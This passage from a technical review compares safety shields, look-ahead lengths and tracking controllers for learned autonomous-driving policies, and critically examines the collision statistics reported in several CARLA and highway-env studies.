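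The emergency manoeuvre can also be a swerve. Pek and Althoff's formula gives the time to move sideways by a distance *d* at an acceleration *a* as √(2*d*/*a*) seconds, plus the steering delay. A shift of 3.5 m at 8 m/s² takes 0.94 seconds. A car at 25 m/s travels 23 m in that time, but needs 39 m to stop at the same 8 m/s². Above roughly 15 m/s, swerving around a stationary obstacle takes less road than braking, provided the next lane is free. Their planner still tries braking first because passengers tend to prefer it.

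The argument holds only if the fail-safe plan ends in a state that remains safe indefinitely, which Pek and Althoff call invariably safe in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. Stopping in a suitable place meets this requirement, but stopping in the middle of a junction may not, so *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) makes the safe state depend on the manoeuvre. On a motorway, the car need not stop. *SanDRA* (2025), which applies fail-safe plans to a driving agent built on a language model, gives the example of handing over to a cruise controller that has its own proof of correctness.

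The shield rejects more plans when its emergency manoeuvre is gentle. Braking from 15 m/s to a stop takes 1.9 seconds at 8 m/s² and 7.5 seconds at 2 m/s², and other cars could reach far more of the road in the longer time. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* also describes this trade-off between comfortable stops and fewer rejected plans.

The guarantee covers only accidents that the car itself would cause. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) calls this "legal safety". It accounts for anything other road users may do within traffic rules, but a crash that follows from their breaking those rules doesn't count against the car. The paper also tests the method in critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. Even with a planner that was unaware of other road users, the car executed only safe trajectories,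 so the avoidance must have come from the verification layer.

### Crossing traffic at three junctions in Aachen

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff) applies a simplified version of this scheme to a learned policy. The policy picks one of 63 manoeuvres, each a combination of lane, direction at the junction and acceleration, and a conventional planner turns the choice into a path. The shield masks every manoeuvre that fails a safety check. The check covers 0.4 seconds of the planned path plus one of two emergency endings: braking at 8 m/s² to a standstill, or accelerating until the car has left the junction and then braking.

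A lane check keeps a safe distance from the cars ahead and, during lane changes, from all cars in the new lane. For crossing traffic, a junction check finds each area where the car's lane overlaps a lane that another vehicle could take, and calculates the earliest time that vehicle could arrive. The plan, including its emergency ending, must keep the car out of the area from that time on. If another car is 30 m from the overlap and travelling at 10 m/s, it will probably arrive in three seconds, but it could arrive in 1.8 seconds if it accelerates at 8 m/s², so the shield must use the earlier time.

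The researchers used drone recordings of real traffic, removed one car from each scene, and had the agent try to drive from that car's starting point to its destination. They trained separate agents with both checks, with one, and with neither. The table shows collisions per scene, followed by the share of scenes in which the agent reached its goal, for scenes that the agents had not trained on.

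| Junction | No check | Lane check only | Junction check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 4.1%, 65.9% | 1.9%, 75.8% | 4.5%, 43.3% | 0%, 29.9% |
| Frankenburg | 7.2%, 44.4% | 4.6%, 54.6% | 4.9%, 30.4% | 0%, 25.3% |
| Heckstraße | 1.4%, 75.0% | 2.4%, 71.2% | 2.4%, 51.7% | 0%, 28.8% |

With both checks, there were no collisions in about 1,450 test scenes, which supports a collision rate of at most about 0.2%. The unchecked agents had roughly 70 collisions in the same scenes. At Heckstraße, the 1.4% corresponds to only about four collisions, so the small differences in that row mean little.

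Neither check was enough alone. With only the junction check active, for example, the car could accelerate out of a junction even if there was no room behind the car ahead.

With both checks, the agent reached its goal in fewer than a third of the scenes. Collisions fell by more than the reduced driving would explain. If they had fallen in proportion to goals reached, the Frankenburg rate would have dropped from 7.2% to about 4%, but it dropped to zero. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the low goal rate to cautious settings and suggest building more traffic rules into the check. The shield doesn't account for signs and right of way, so it has to allow for a car pulling out even when that car should wait. The researchers excluded a fourth, more complex junction because the shielded agent mostly stopped there.

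The tests also excluded collisions that were not the agent's fault, such as being hit from behind. Cars in a recording cannot react to the agent, so some of these crashes would not happen on a real road. But a car that stops more often gives others more chances to run into it, and the table cannot show whether the shield raised that risk. The tests left out pedestrians, cyclists, and scenes that started in an unsafe state, and they gave the agent exact positions.

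### Look-ahead lengths from 0.6 to 2.8 seconds on an on-ramp

*Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts of different lengths. Its simulation, a modified version of highway-env, has a 100 m merging lane beside a motorway lane. Several cars share one learned policy, which picks a manoeuvre every 0.2 seconds, and PID controllers carry it out. In the hardest setting, four to six of these cars share the road with three to five simulated human drivers, and all of them start at 25 to 27 m/s.

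The shield, called a safety supervisor, must check several learned cars at once. Six cars with five manoeuvres each have 15,625 joint choices, too many to test five times a second. The supervisor therefore checks the cars one by one, giving priority to cars on the merging lane, especially those near its end, and to cars close behind another. For each car, it projects the proposed manoeuvre over the look-ahead period. It assumes that cars it has already checked will carry out their approved manoeuvres and that the remaining learned cars will repeat their last one, and it predicts human drivers with standard traffic formulas. If two paths come too close, it substitutes the manoeuvre whose smallest gap over the period is largest.

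| Look-ahead | Collision rate, medium traffic | Collision rate, hard traffic | Average speed, hard traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0.07 | 0.16 | 21.7 m/s |
| 0.6 s | 0.03 | 0.14 | 22.5 m/s |
| 1.2 s | 0.01 | 0.03 | 22.6 m/s |
| 1.4 s | 0 | 0 | 22.6 m/s |
| 1.6 s | 0 | 0 | 22.7 m/s |
| 1.8 s | 0 | 0 | 23.0 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 0 | 0.03 | 22.5 m/s |
| 2.4 s | 0 | 0.05 | 21.3 m/s |
| 2.8 s | 0.01 | 0.05 | 21.8 m/s |

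In light traffic, there were no collisions with or without the supervisor.

With braking of 5 m/s², a safety check that looks 0.6 seconds ahead can handle a closing speed of up to 6 m/s, and one that looks 1.4 seconds ahead can handle up to 14 m/s. Merging cars travel at similar speeds, so 1.4 seconds is usually enough. But a car that had to stop at the end of the ramp from 25 m/s, braking at the same rate, would need a check that looks 2.5 seconds ahead.

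Chen and colleagues attribute the more surprising rise beyond two seconds to growing forecast errors. They had added 5% random noise to the human drivers' acceleration and steering, so the actual paths drifted away from the predicted ones. The forecast also assumes that each learned car repeats one manoeuvre, which becomes less accurate with time because few cars do so for 2.8 seconds. The supervisor picks a replacement manoeuvre by the smallest gap anywhere in the forecast, so a doubtful conflict late in the period can outweigh a real one early in it.

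Each rate seems to come from about 90 test runs, 30 for each of three random seeds. With no collisions in 90 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3.3%, so the 0 at 1.8 seconds and the 0.03 at 2.0 seconds may well reflect the same underlying rate. The three middle settings together had no collisions in about 270 runs, while the three longest had about a dozen, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But the agents had also trained with the supervisor active, so part of the difference may come from what they learned. The drop from 0.16 to 0 is large enough to trust for this simulator. The best lookahead of 1.4 to 1.8 seconds is much less certain, and there is no reason to expect it to carry over to other traffic.

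The supervisor also had an advantage that no real car has, because it predicted the simulated human drivers with the same formulas that moved them, apart from the noise. These formulas don't imitate humans very convincingly. Chen and colleagues note that the simulated drivers don't take into account that the merging lane ends, which sometimes leaves them waiting on the ramp. Having the formulas was not enough to prevent collisions, though, since a conventional planner that used the same driver models without any learning had a collision rate of 0.40 in hard traffic.

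Unlike the junction shield, the supervisor didn't slow traffic down. In medium traffic, the average speed rose from 20.3 to 24.1 m/s with a look-ahead of 1.6 seconds. The speeds call for some caution, because the paper gives the light-traffic result for that setting as 27.72 m/s in one table and 25.72 m/s in another.

### Lane changes without a long forecast

A shield can also work without forecasting several seconds ahead if it keeps a large enough distance at every moment. Hegde and Bouroche built such a shield for much the same merging task in *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*. It runs 15 times a second in each car, with no central supervisor, and checks only one step ahead.

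The shield requires a gap of at least half a second of travel, or 14 m at 28 m/s, plus a small buffer. A barrier function lets the spare gap beyond this minimum shrink by at most 3.25% per step. With 20 m to spare, the gap can shrink by 0.65 m in the next step, which allows a closing speed of almost 10 m/s, and with 10 m to spare, the allowed speed is half that. The spare gap must therefore always cover about two seconds at the current closing speed, so the limit partly serves as a two-second look-ahead. For lane changes, the shield applies the same test to the nearest cars ahead and behind in the target lane. If the test fails halfway through a lane change, the car steers back.

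In 100 test episodes, the shielded agents had no crashes, while agents trained without the shield averaged 6.3 in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic. The shield raised the average speed slightly in light traffic, from 27.7 to 28.4 m/s, and lowered it in moderate traffic, from 27.3 to 26.5 m/s. Zero crashes in 100 episodes is consistent with a crash rate of up to about 3%, so the crash count alone would be weak evidence. Hegde and Bouroche also recorded the smallest gap at each evaluation during training, and in moderate traffic it never fell below half a second with the shield. These gaps are more informative than the crash count because they show that the shield enforced its rule even when no crash was close.

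The traffic was easier than in the study by Chen and colleagues, with at most eight cars starting 50 m apart. All the cars were automated and shared their exact positions and speeds without delay. The shield isn't designed for drivers who behave unpredictably. If no speed within the car's limits satisfies the safety rule, the shield's optimisation can relax the rule at a heavy penalty, so the guarantee holds only while the car has a safe speed available.

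### Old observations

Real sensors and radio links add delay. If an observation is 0.2 seconds old, a car moving at 25 m/s has travelled 5 m since it was made, and the lead car may have been braking during that time. In the RSS formula, this delay has the same effect as 0.2 seconds of extra reaction time and adds 5 m to the required gap. That would be more than a third of the minimum gap used by Hegde and Bouroche's shield.

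The correction is harder to calculate when several road users can move in different directions. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops shields for this case and tests them in CARLA. A shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state the traffic could have reached since the last observation. If a pedestrian on a grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions at each step, they could be on any of 5 squares after a delay of one step and any of 13 after two. Each extra step of delay rules out more actions, and a long enough delay may leave none that is safe in every possible state.

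### Unlimited look-ahead with an inexact model

The highway shield of Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, has no time limit on how far ahead it checks. Before the agent drives, a program uses a simplified model of highway-env to calculate, for every state and action, the probability that the car will ever come within 20 m of another vehicle, even if it picks the safest action at every later step. The shield uses the resulting table of permitted actions while the agent drives. In the highway tests, the researchers set the acceptable risk to zero.

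With three lanes and a variable speed, the agent still crashed a small number of times during shielded training. Rieder and colleagues attributed these crashes to an imperfect world model. They had already had to add the previous action to the model, because in highway-env the car's speed after it idles or changes lane also depends on the action before that. The resulting table had 232,216 entries, compared with 8,355 for three lanes at a fixed speed.

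The calculation was exact, but the "zero risk" applied to the model of highway-env, not to the simulator itself. Highway-env is open software with simple rules, and the researchers knew its code. If a model of it can omit something that leads to crashes, a model of human drivers will omit more.

### Recurring digits in a four-task comparison

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) has the broadest set of results on merging and crossing. It covers four highway-env tasks, each in four kinds of traffic from steady to highly variable. The shield reduces the average collision rate across all of them by 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069.

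This shield works with a risk budget. Each action has a risk score that rises as the car gets closer to other vehicles or, on the racetrack, to the edge of the road. The shield divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps to get the highest score it will accept. With a budget of 5 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.05 per step. If the car has used 3 by the halfway point, the limit drops to 2/50, or 0.04. Dense or rapidly changing traffic lowers it further. When a proposed action exceeds the limit, the shield substitutes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

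The look-ahead bound creates a weakness in traffic, because the design's cost function depends on distance, while the room a car needs depends on closing speed. A 10 m margin is enough for a car braking at 5 m/s² from a closing speed of 10 m/s, but not from 15 m/s. The budget also gives a car more freedom after an uneventful start, although its earlier driving has no bearing on whether it can stop now. Tomashevskiy proves that every executed action stays within the limit, but only by assuming that an acceptable fallback always exists.

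| Task | Collision rate without shield | Collision rate with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.1119 | 0.0120 |
| Highway | 0.0855 | 0.0051 |
| Intersection | 0.0450 | 0.0073 |
| Racetrack | 0.0863 | 0.0032 |

These averages are correctly calculated from the paper's more detailed results, but in those results the same digits appear in measurements that should be unrelated.

| Task | Traffic variability | Collision rate | Proximity risk | Minimum distance |
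|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, no shield | Mild | 0.1231 | 0.900 | 12.31 |
| Merging, no shield | Average | 0.1992 | 1.000 | 19.92 |
| Merging, no shield | High | 0.0254 | 1.000 | 25.41 |
| Merging, shield | Average | 0.0191 | 0.0191 | 19.10 |
| Merging, shield | High | 0.0198 | 0.0198 | 19.80 |
| Racetrack, shield | Mild | 0.0022 | 0.0218 | 2.18 |
| Racetrack, shield | Average | 0.0039 | 0.0392 | 3.92 |
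| Racetrack, shield | High | 0.0045 | 0.0453 | 4.53 |

In eight cases, the collision rate and the minimum distance have the same digits with the decimal point moved, though there is no reason for a share of runs to match a length in this way. The standard deviations also repeat. For merging without the shield in mildly variable traffic, the paper gives 0.046 for the collision rate, the proximity risk and the minimum distance, and almost all the other settings show the same repetition. A scaling error may explain why the unshielded collision rate for merging oddly falls from 0.1992 to 0.0254 when the traffic becomes most variable. If the last figure had been scaled from 25.41 in the same way as the previous two, it would have been 0.2541.

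Someone may have pasted values into the wrong columns and rescaled them, or the error may be more serious. The tables alone don't show which numbers, if any, are real measurements. This means the 91.6% is not a usable estimate of this shield's effect, and the result adds very little to the evidence from the other studies. Tomashevskiy supplied code, configurations and fixed random seeds with the paper, so another group could rerun the experiments to check.

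## Direct control compared with a planned path and a tracking controller

Researchers can measure how a low-level controller affects crashes by training two versions of one network, one that outputs steering and pedal commands and one that outputs a path for a controller to follow, and driving both over the same routes without a shield. Wu and colleagues did this in CARLA in 2022, as a first step towards a system that combines the two outputs. The path version hit fewer vehicles but far more fixed objects, mostly in turns.

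### The same network with two outputs

Both versions processed the image from one front camera with the same type of network and learned by imitating Roach, a driving agent that receives the exact positions of everything in the simulator. They differed only in their final layers and in the error that training minimised. The direct version output throttle, brake and steering for the current moment. The path version output four waypoints, half a second apart, and two PID controllers turned these into commands. Wu and colleagues trained both in four simulated towns and tested them on four routes in two other towns. Each version made 48 runs, driving every route 12 times in four kinds of weather.

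| Measure | Direct control | Path with PID controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 32.45 ± 2.23 | 28.29 ± 3.03 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 1.25 per km, 50.90% in turns | 0.85 per km, 38.70% in turns |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 0.23 per km, 10.00% in turns | 0.77 per km, 64.20% in turns |
| Off-road errors | 0.59 per km, 46.15% in turns | 0.74 per km, 62.90% in turns |
| Car blocked | 0.41 per km, 50.00% in turns | 0.77 per km, 64.20% in turns |

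A car counts as blocked if it stays stuck for 60 seconds. The path version's figures for blocked cars and for collisions with fixed objects are identical. This may be a misprint, or every car that hit a fixed object may have got stuck there.

The two kinds of collision together occurred 1.48 times per km with direct control and 1.62 times per km with the path version. The type of output affected what the car hit much more than how often it hit something.

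The percentages are consistent with about 44 km of driving for the direct version, with 55 vehicle collisions, 10 collisions with fixed objects and 26 off-road errors, and about 36 km for the path version, with 31, 28 and 27 respectively. If these events were independent, chance alone would produce the gap in fixed-object collisions less than once in a thousand experiments, the gap in vehicle collisions about once in ten, and the gap in off-road errors about half the time. Only the fixed-object result is clear, and it comes from just four routes. The path version hit fixed objects while turning about 18 times, compared with once for direct control, but a few awkward corners, each driven 12 times, could account for most of those crashes.

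### Late reactions and poor tracking

Wu and colleagues attribute the direct version's vehicle collisions to late reactions. It learns to match the expert's command at a single moment, while the path version learns to predict the expert's positions over the next two seconds, which reflect any braking the expert does in that time.

Suppose the expert is driving at 5 m/s, holds that speed for another second and then brakes at 5 m/s² for a cyclist. The correct command is still a little throttle. But the correct waypoints, at half-second intervals, are 2.5, 5, 6.9 and 7.5 m ahead, so the last ones are closer together. A controller that averages the gaps between them, as the standard Bench2Drive controller does, gets a target speed of 3.3 m/s and brakes immediately, one second before the expert. In this example, the early braking depends on the controller's averaging as well as on the network's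 prediction.

The breakdown by turns only partly supports this explanation. About three-quarters of the path version's advantage in vehicle collisions came from turns, where it had 0.33 collisions per km of total driving and direct control had 0.64. Elsewhere the rates were 0.52 and 0.61. Late reactions may well cause the most collisions at junctions, where other cars cross. However, the path version also got stuck in turns more often, and a car stuck against a wall can't hit crossing traffic.

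Wu and colleagues blame the path version's trouble in turns on its PID controllers, which did not follow the predicted path closely enough. Their example is a big turn in which the car leaves a sensible path. They took the PID gains from NEAT, an earlier CARLA system, and describe them as finely tuned, but gains tuned on one network's paths may suit another's less well. Manufacturers usually rely on more sophisticated methods than PID, such as model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the vehicle to predict the effect of different commands and picks the ones that keep it closest to the path.

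Poor tracking is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The predicted paths may also have been worse in turns, and four waypoints describe a tight corner only roughly. The paper doesn't test the same paths with a better controller, which would have separated tracking errors from errors in the paths themselves.

### Mixing the commands

If the two outputs fail in different places, a car might do better using both. Wu and colleagues convert the predicted path into commands with the PID controllers, then take a weighted average of these and the direct commands. The car counts as turning if at least half of its steering commands over the past second exceeded 0.1, on a scale where 1 is full lock. In a turn, the direct commands get a weight of 0.7 and the path's commands 0.3. Otherwise the weights are reversed.

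Applying this rule to the two networks in the table, without further training, raised the driving score to 45.03. Vehicle collisions fell to 0.62 per km, fewer than with either network alone, while collisions with fixed objects stayed at the direct version's level of 0.22.

The full system, Trajectory-guided Control Prediction (TCP), uses a single network to output both direct commands and a planned path. The direct output predicts commands for several steps ahead and uses the planned path to decide which parts of the image to examine. Switching from the direct commands alone to a weighted average of those commands and the tracking controller's commands reduced vehicle collisions from 0.90 to 0.37 per km and raised the driving score from 46.08 to 57.01. Off-road errors fell from 0.54 to 0.14 per km, while collisions with fixed objects rose from 0.04 to 0.08. The car completed about 85% of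 its routes either way, so the improvement didn't come from driving less. How the outputs were used to control the car therefore made a large difference, even with the same network design.

The benefit may come mostly from averaging two imperfect estimates, which reduces their errors whenever those errors differ, rather than from the rule about turns. Scores were comparable when the researchers gave both outputs equal weight or even reversed the weights, while using only the supposedly better output in each situation did poorly.

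Averaging can also be dangerous in an emergency. If the direct output is full braking on a straight road and the path involves no braking, the average is a brake command of 0.3. Wu and colleagues instead used the larger of the two brake commands for their entry in the public CARLA competition.

### From 183.3 to 12.7 collisions per 100 miles in TORCS

An older experiment shows a much larger advantage for a predicted path. In *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019), Glassner, Gispan and colleagues at General Motors trained networks to drive in the racing game TORCS, on highway-like tracks with parked cars as obstacles.

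| Version | Collisions per 100 miles |
|---|---|
| Direct commands | 183.3 |
| Predicted path | 12.7 |
| Path, plus training to estimate lane position and distances to other cars | 0.83 |
| The same, plus extra training on the hardest examples | 0 |

The direct version output the car's steering, acceleration and braking commands, and crashed about once every 880 m. The path version predicted five points on the car's path over the next 1.5 seconds. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a feedback rule that weighs tracking errors against the effort of correcting them, then steered the car along those points. The researchers planned a separate safety check on the path but did not build it, so no such check contributed to these results.

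The path version also had a different training loss, so the change from 183.3 to 12.7 may not come entirely from the new output and controller. When the expert passes some parked cars on the left and others on the right, a network that minimises its average squared error learns to aim between the two, straight at the car. The path version could predict two separate paths and take the more likely one. Glassner and colleagues did not test this loss with direct commands, so its share of the improvement is unknown, though it could be large on tracks full of parked cars.

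Glassner and colleagues also tried a network that predicted a sequence of future commands and applied them without a controller. It drove even worse than the version that output one command at a time, so predicting further ahead was evidently not enough. They attributed the failure to the lack of feedback. A controller can compare the car's position with a planned path and correct small errors before they build up, but a sequence of steering angles provides no positions for that comparison.

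Training the network to estimate distances later cut collisions by a factor of 15 with the controller unchanged, slightly more than the factor of 14 from switching to paths. The final result of zero collisions came from more than 480 miles of driving, which supports a rate of at most about 0.6 collisions per 100 miles.

### Action spaces in reinforcement learning

Networks that imitate recorded drivers commonly output a path, while reinforcement learning policies usually control the vehicle directly. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, found that most methods with continuous actions apply the policy's output directly to the simulator's controls. In a minority, the policy sets a target, such as a speed, for a PID controller to reach.

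With direct control, the designer still has to choose an action space, the set of commands available to the policy, and a poor choice can make good driving impossible. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes agents that struggled to stay aligned with the road because the simulator's default list contained only sharp steering angles. The researchers replaced some of these with angles as small as 2 degrees. A car with 2.8 m between its axles follows a curve with a radius of about 80 m at 2 degrees and about 16 m at 10 degrees. An agent limited to sharp angles would have to zigzag along a gentle bend, and any resulting crashes would look like failures of learning.

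A continuous range of angles causes the opposite problem, because the policy can jump between extremes. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a policy that output the steering angle learned to turn the steering wheel at up to 18,000 degrees per second, fast enough to go from full left to full right in one simulation step of 0.05 seconds. The researchers made the policy output the wheel's turning speed instead, capped at 700 degrees per second, so the same movement takes at least 1.3 seconds.

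Limiting steering changes can also speed up learning. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) compared a policy that picked from 11 steering positions with one that picked from five small adjustments to the current position. In CARLA, the second policy began to converge after about a million steps, roughly twice as fast as the first, and had a comparable success rate. Both policies could only set the throttle to 0 or 0.2 and could not brake, so the comparison provides little evidence about avoiding collisions.

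Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, argue that direct control makes the car's motion as jittery as the network's output, while a fixed tracking controller cannot adapt to the policy's decisions or to sudden changes in traffic. They instead use two learned policies. One picks a target lane and position about once a second, and the other outputs steering and acceleration ten times a second.

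They tested this against several other designs in highway-env. Comparing two of these comes close to isolating the effect of the controller. In both, a policy picks a discrete manoeuvre once a second, but one uses a PID controller to carry it out and the other uses a second learned policy.

| Design | Collision rate | Average speed | Lane changes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 0.01% | 8.87 m/s | 1.11 |
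| Manoeuvres with PID | 0.33% | 10.43 m/s | 6.22 |
| Manoeuvres with learned control | 0.09% | 11.03 m/s | 7.62 |
| Two-level design of Jin and colleagues, no safety mechanism | 0.07% | 12.68 m/s | 8.19 |

The design with a learned controller had less than a third as many collisions as the one with a PID controller, and it drove slightly faster. Its collision rate was also lower in traffic recorded on German motorways, at 0.08% compared with 0.20%. These results support the case against fixed controllers, but the two designs come from different papers and may differ in other ways. Jin and colleagues also don't report the PID controller's gain settings, so poor tuning could explain the result.

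Direct control had the lowest collision rate, mainly because it followed the car ahead. It was the slowest design and rarely changed lanes, and the researchers call it over-conservative. The unit of the collision rate is unclear. It can't be collisions per episode, because 0.01% is too small for 100 test episodes. If the rate is per second of driving, 0.01% is about one collision in the whole test and 0.33% is about 33.

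In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) see the limits of a fixed controller as an advantage. They let a policy choose from predefined speed changes and lane changes. They argue that designers can reuse cruise control and lane assistance, and that the car will never perform a strange manoeuvre outside the list. Their best policies chose speed and lane changes separately and outperformed a policy with continuous targets. But all of their policies acted through motion controllers and had hard safety limits, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of either.

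### The tracking controller behind most Bench2Drive scores

In the main comparison of *Bench2Drive-Plan*, 16 of the 17 methods output a path and one outputs commands. The settings of the standard Bench2Drive controller therefore affect almost every score on the benchmark. Its six PID gains are the same ones that Wu and colleagues used in 2022 and partly blamed for crashes in turns.

The controller is also crude, despite its three-term formula. Its speed gain is so high that the proportional term alone raises the throttle to its cap when the car is only 0.15 m/s too slow, so below 5 m/s the throttle works almost like an on-off switch.

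In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) discovered a less visible problem with the controller's steering. The controller calculates one angle towards a point on the policy's path and another towards the next target point on the benchmark's route. If the angle to the route point is smaller, or the tracking error is large, it steers towards the route point instead of the policy's path. The rule was meant to steady the car on straight roads, but in some scenarios it replaced the policy's steering in more than half of frames.

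This substitution helps when a policy drifts out of its lane, because the controller brings the car back. But it can cause a crash when the policy plans to swerve around a stopped car. If the planned angle is 20 degrees and the next route point lies at 3 degrees, the controller uses the smaller angle and may steer into the stopped car. The benchmark then counts the crash against the policy.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched off the substitution for two camera-based networks, UniAD and VAD, without retraining them. They also tested a driving agent that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the route points.

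| Driver | Standard controller | Policy's own steering only |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | driving score 53.42, success rate 30% | 19.76, 0% |
| VAD | 52.37, 30% | 52.49, 30% |
| Constant 5 m/s | 48.57, 20% | not applicable |

This is close to an ideal test of a controller, since the weights and routes stayed the same and only one steering rule changed. UniAD lost almost two-thirds of its score, while VAD was unaffected. On the full benchmark of 220 routes, *Bench2Drive-Plan* lists the two as practically equal, at 38.69 and 38.65, so two policies can score almost the same with the standard controller despite a large difference between them.

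The test used only ten routes, so UniAD's fall from 30% to zero is a difference of three routes. The driving score also doesn't show how many extra crashes UniAD had. Still, a fall of 34 points is hard to dismiss. A blind driver scored within five points of both networks, which suggests that these routes mostly reward following the route.

The controller can also cause a crash through its speed control, because its target speed is an average over the whole path and policies plan over different periods. In *Bench2Drive-Plan*, some planners output 80 positions over eight seconds, while several variants of VAD output 30 over three seconds. For example, a policy waiting at a junction for crossing traffic to clear might correctly plan to stand still for three more seconds and then accelerate at 2 m/s². A three-second path has an average speed of zero, so the controller keeps the brakes on. An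 eight-second path covers 25 m, for an average of about 3.1 m/s. If the controller receives that whole path, it applies the throttle immediately and the car pulls out into traffic, even though the policy's plan was correct.

Tuning can't make a fixed set of gains work at every speed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration* (2025), a controller that combined MPC and PID followed its path acceptably at the speed it was tuned for, but the car left the track at other speeds.

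Some comparisons use different controllers for different policies. In the CARLA tests of *VLADriveBench* (2026), most models used the Bench2Drive controller and the simulator's physics. For one model, Alpamayo, an MPC calculated the car's next position and speed, and the software placed the car there directly. A weak PID controller or a loss of grip could not make that car drift off its path, so a difference in collisions between Alpamayo and the others would partly reflect how the simulator moved the cars.

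### Learning the commands as well as the path

Two recent systems keep the planned path but train a network to produce the commands. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional controllers are designed for a smooth path and a known vehicle, while a learned policy changes its path at every update, sometimes with sudden jumps in speed. They also cite earlier work in which retuning the controller gains alone significantly improved driving.

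Their system, DIVA, addresses a weakness that Wu and colleagues identified in direct control, which is training on one moment at a time. During training, DIVA runs its proposed commands through a model of the car and compares the resulting positions, headings and speeds with the expert's over the next two seconds. The network therefore outputs commands but learns from the motion they produce, much as a path-based policy does. This also avoids relying on recorded commands, which can miss a brief tap on the brakes because the training data contain four samples per second while the car receives 20 commands per second.

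DIVA reached a driving score of 86.7 on Bench2Drive, 3.3 points above the widely used system that Wang and colleagues compared it with. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, fell by almost half, and the car switched its brakes on and off 64% less often. But Wang and colleagues trained the planner and the new controller together, so the 3.3-point gain doesn't isolate the controller's effect.

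*Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) reports collisions separately. Its network predicts a path, and the researchers compared a PID controller with a configuration that added a trained control output. On 217 Bench2Drive routes, the configuration with the added output scored 5.16 points higher on driving score and had fewer vehicle collisions, 0.42 per route instead of 0.66. Wu and colleagues found the opposite when they replaced a path with direct commands. The extra training may account for some of the difference, since the researchers caution that the two configurations do not share weights.

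Some of the safety may also have come from the car standing still. The control configuration got stuck on 42 routes, and on 26 of them the control output held the brakes on while the predicted path had the car moving, usually at 2 to 3.5 m/s. For a separate run, the researchers added a rule that returns the throttle and brake to the PID controller if the car has stood still for 20 seconds while the predicted path has it moving. The PID controller keeps control until the car reaches 2 m/s or three seconds have passed.

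## A rule-based guard on the final steering and throttle command

A shield can also check the controller's output, which is only two numbers, one for steering and one for the pedals. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds such a shield, called a guard, to a finished CARLA driving model without retraining it. On routes with unfamiliar hazards, the guard raised the success rate from 70.7% to 81.3% and reduced collisions. It slightly lowered the scores on familiar routes.

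The driving model is TransFuser v6, or TFv6. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained it to imitate a rule-based driver that reads the simulator's state. The network combines cameras, radar and LiDAR (laser range measurements) and outputs a path and a target speed, which conventional controllers turn into steering, throttle and brake. *Supplementary Material for LEAD* reports that adjusting the controller and how it selects route points raised TFv6's driving score from 50.0 to 57.7 on a benchmark with routes of about 2 km.

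The guard acts on the command the controllers output. It combines the two pedals into one number, throttle minus brake, which runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). Five rules limit this number or the steering command.

| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | An obstacle is on the planned path | Cuts the throttle, then brakes |
| Speed limit | The car exceeds an urban speed limit | Reduces the throttle, then brakes mildly |
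| Red light | The car is running out of room to stop at a red light | Brakes to a stop |
| Pedestrian | A pedestrian is in front of the car or about to step there | Brakes early |
| Steering | The steering command is too sharp for the speed | Reduces the steering |

The guard applies its rules using the radar measurements and three outputs that TFv6 already computes: a list of detected objects, an overhead map of the scene and the planned path. Other models can use the same guard if they have similar outputs.

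### Which obstacles count

The collision rule joins the planned waypoints into a line and considers only obstacles within a certain distance of it. With a limit of 1.5 m, for example, it would ignore a parked car 2 m from the line, and on a bend the area it checks would curve with the road. A shield that brakes for anything in a fixed box ahead of the car will stop for parked cars at the kerb and for oncoming cars on a bend.

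When the planned path swings out to one side for some time, the guard narrows the corridor, on the assumption that the policy is steering around an obstacle. Without this exception, the guard might stop the car behind every obstacle that the policy was about to pass. But the narrower corridor reduces the safety margin just when the car comes closest to the obstacle.

The corridor follows the policy's planned path, which may differ from the path the car takes. If TFv6's controllers let the car drift off the planned path in turns, as Wu and colleagues suspected theirs did, the car could hit an object that the collision rule ignored.

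The guard looks for obstacles in this corridor in two ways. The first takes the objects the network detects and adds their speeds from radar. The second treats any solid radar reflection in the corridor as an obstacle, because the network may not recognise a hay bale or a crocodile if its training data contained none. Checking only the corridor keeps the car from braking for walls and lamp posts beside the road. If the two methods disagree, the guard applies the stricter limit.

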